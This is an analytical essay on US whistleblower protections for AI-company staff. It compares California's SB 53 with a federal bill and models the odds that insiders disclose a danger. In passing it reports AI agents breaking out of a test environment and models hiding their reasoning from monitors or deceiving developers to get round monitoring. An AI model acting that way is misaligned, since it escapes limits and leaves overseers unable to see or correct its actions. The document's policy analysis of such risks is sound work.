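Most American whistleblower law protects people who report crimes or other violations. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, covers staff of listed AI companies only if they report securities or shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. A researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may have no violation to report. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model might break out of its test environment, as agents did in July 2026, and warned a government body beforehand.

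Senator Grassley's bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, both try to close this gap. FindLaw reproduces SB 53's whistleblower rules, and Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definitions.

| | Federal bill | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What danger counts | A "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security that the company has failed to respond to appropriately | A "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
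| Which kinds of AI harm | Any | Expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; a model that evades control |
| Who may report it | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Whom they may tell | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues with power to act | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues with power to act |

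SB 53 and the federal bill use almost identical phrases for danger, but the rest of their wording makes their coverage very different. Suppose a company's chatbot encourages vulnerable users to kill themselves, and an employee believes hundreds could die over a year. SB 53 would not protect her report, because the deaths would happen one at a time and the harm is not on its list. It also would not protect a report that criminals could direct a model to attack hospitals, however many people might die, because a human would be in charge of the attack. The federal bill could cover both reports.

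Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read "substantial and specific" as requiring a catastrophe. The bill's weak point is the phrase about the company's response. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it makes the employee prove both the danger and the company's failure to deal with it, which no comparable statute does. A company could point to almost any response, even a superficial one, and claim that the employee had no protection. The condition makes some sense, since an employee has less need to go to Congress about a danger that her company is already fixing. But she may not be able to see what other teams are doing about it. The Institute for Law & AI nevertheless judged the bill favorably, mainly because it protects people who report a danger but cannot name a broken law.

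SB 53 covers more wrongdoing than its catastrophe threshold suggests, because it also creates new violations to report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee, not only those who work on safety, can now report a company for failing to disclose a critical safety incident, or a large developer for making misleading statements about catastrophic risk or not following its own framework. The frameworks' vagueness limits the last of these. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation but leaves unclear what counts as violating a framework.

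The new duties cover only some cases of deception by models. Mills's sources described models that hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Under SB 53, a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts as a critical safety incident, which the company must report to the state within 15 days. This applies only if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Much of the behavior that worries safety researchers first appears in such tests.

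Both measures leave out people who may know a great deal. SB 53 excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to attack models to find weaknesses. Neither measure clearly protects employees of outside evaluators, and neither protects someone who goes to the press. Outside evaluators are not on either list of permitted recipients, although talking to one was at the center of OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed.

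The remedies are also uneven. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. This rule favors the employee, but the state can fine companies with revenues above $500 million at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation. The federal bill offers reinstatement and double back pay. It also bars companies from using contracts to waive these rights, but it does not mention equity, which Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add.

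Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The similar amendment to the annual defense bill gave the proposal another chance. Lawmakers were still circulating draft text for the defense bill in November, though the main fight was over chip exports (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and won a House seat in November, wants federal whistleblower protections for AI staff, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

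### A worked estimate

Suppose a danger signal appears inside an AI company and outsiders can't see it. The chance that an employee brings it to light is roughly the product of three chances:

chance of disclosure = R × [1 − (1 − e)^k] × H

R is the chance that the people who see the signal read it as a danger. It applies to the whole group, since colleagues tend to settle on one explanation. If they do read it as a danger, e is the chance that any one witness tells an outside authority, and H is the chance that the authority then acts or makes the matter public. The exponent k is the number of witnesses who in effect decide separately.

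If n people know and each makes up her own mind, k equals n. If they all do whatever the others do, k is 1. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they question people who resemble one another, and they use a formula that also works here as an approximation:

k = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ measures how correlated the witnesses' choices are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The next table assumes e is 5 percent, the low end of the range from surveys in other industries. It gives the middle factor of the product, the chance that at least one witness tells an outside authority.

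| Witnesses | Choices independent (ρ = 0) | Slightly linked (ρ = 0.1) | Strongly linked (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 17% | 8% |
| 20 | 64% | 30% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 38% | 10% |

If witnesses decide independently, having 100 of them makes a report almost certain, but if their choices are strongly linked, going from five witnesses to 100 raises the chance of a report by only two percentage points. No study has measured how strongly such choices are linked (ρ) among employees who know about wrongdoing, but AI staff work under the same managers, hold shares in the same company, hear about the same dismissals and often share a view of what their company is for.

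With 20 witnesses, ρ of 0.1, e of 5 percent, and an assumed 50 percent for both R and H, the chance of disclosure is 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.5, or about 7 percent. The table below changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low to high | Basis | Chance of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses read it as a danger (R) | 25% to 90% | Assumed | 4% to 13% |
| Number of witnesses (n) | 5 to 100 | Assumed | 4% to 9% |
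| How far choices move together (ρ) | 0.5 to 0 | Assumed | 2% to 16% |
| Each witness tells an outside authority (e) | 1% to 10% | Surveys for 5% to 10%; the 1% is assumed | 2% to 13% |
| The authority acts (H) | 25% to 90% | The Justice Department joins about a quarter of whistleblower suits; the rest is assumed | 4% to 13% |

Whether a secret gets out depends most on how correlated the witnesses' choices are, and almost as much on how willing each witness is to report outside the company. It depends least on how many people know, although people usually cite that number when they argue that a secret can't last.

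The 7 percent falls inside the 4 to 33 percent range from the fraud research, but I would not read much into that, since most of the inputs are guesses. Setting every input to its low value gives 0.1 percent, and setting every input to its high value gives 81 percent. The model can also be too optimistic. In the smoke experiment, groups of three raised the alarm less often than people who were alone. No value of ρ can produce that result, because ρ only links people's choices and does not make each person less willing to act. The volunteer's dilemma also makes each person less willing to act when others could do so instead.

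In other industries, about half of witnesses tell someone inside the organization who has the power to act. If that holds for AI staff who have recognized a danger, the chance that at least one of 20 witnesses tells a manager is 99 percent when their choices are slightly linked and 73 percent when they are strongly linked. A company's leaders will therefore usually know about their staff's concerns long before anyone outside does.

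### Grounds for optimism

AI staff already tell outsiders more than employees in most industries do. More than two dozen people described the internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic to Mills, and Hubinger publicly contradicted his company's reassuring tone and kept his job.

An AI researcher who thinks a model could kill everyone is protecting her own life by reporting it, whereas an accountant who ignores a fraud may never suffer from it. In the whistleblowing game that Choo and colleagues ran, insiders who stood to gain from disclosure spoke up just as often when someone else could do it for them. If fear for her own life has the same effect, ρ and the number of witnesses would matter less than the estimate assumes, because she would not wait for a colleague to report.

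The chance of disclosure also rises with the number of danger signals. If a company produces ten separate signals and each has a 7 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that at least one does is about 52 percent. One disclosure may lead regulators to look for the other nine, as the Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to search its old records.

SB 53 may also improve the odds of reporting inside companies. Large developers must now offer an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report disclosures to officers and directors every quarter. An employee who gets no satisfactory answer after three updates has a record of the company's inaction and a better reason to go to the attorney general.

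### Grounds for pessimism

Most of what AI staff say in public is opinion. Coxon described what his colleagues believed, and the letters asked for policies. The employees who talked about the German wiki did so anonymously, weeks or months after OpenAI's agents had used it. As far as is publicly known, none of them gave a regulator the results of a dangerous test before a release. Outsiders who hear general alarm every week may also stop noticing it, which makes a specific warning easier to miss.

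The pressures that keep staff quiet act on all of them at once. A leak investigation frightens everyone who has talked to an evaluator, and a share sale makes everyone richer on the same day. These are reasons to expect a high ρ, and if ρ is high, having many people who know about a danger provides little protection.

The most serious difference from fraud is timing. The median fraud in ACFE's survey lasted 12 months before it was caught, and the victims could still recover some of their money. An AI company may release a model within weeks or months of testing it. A warning that took as long as a typical fraud tip would count as a success in the fraud figures, but it would reach the public after the model was in use, and perhaps after its successor was too.
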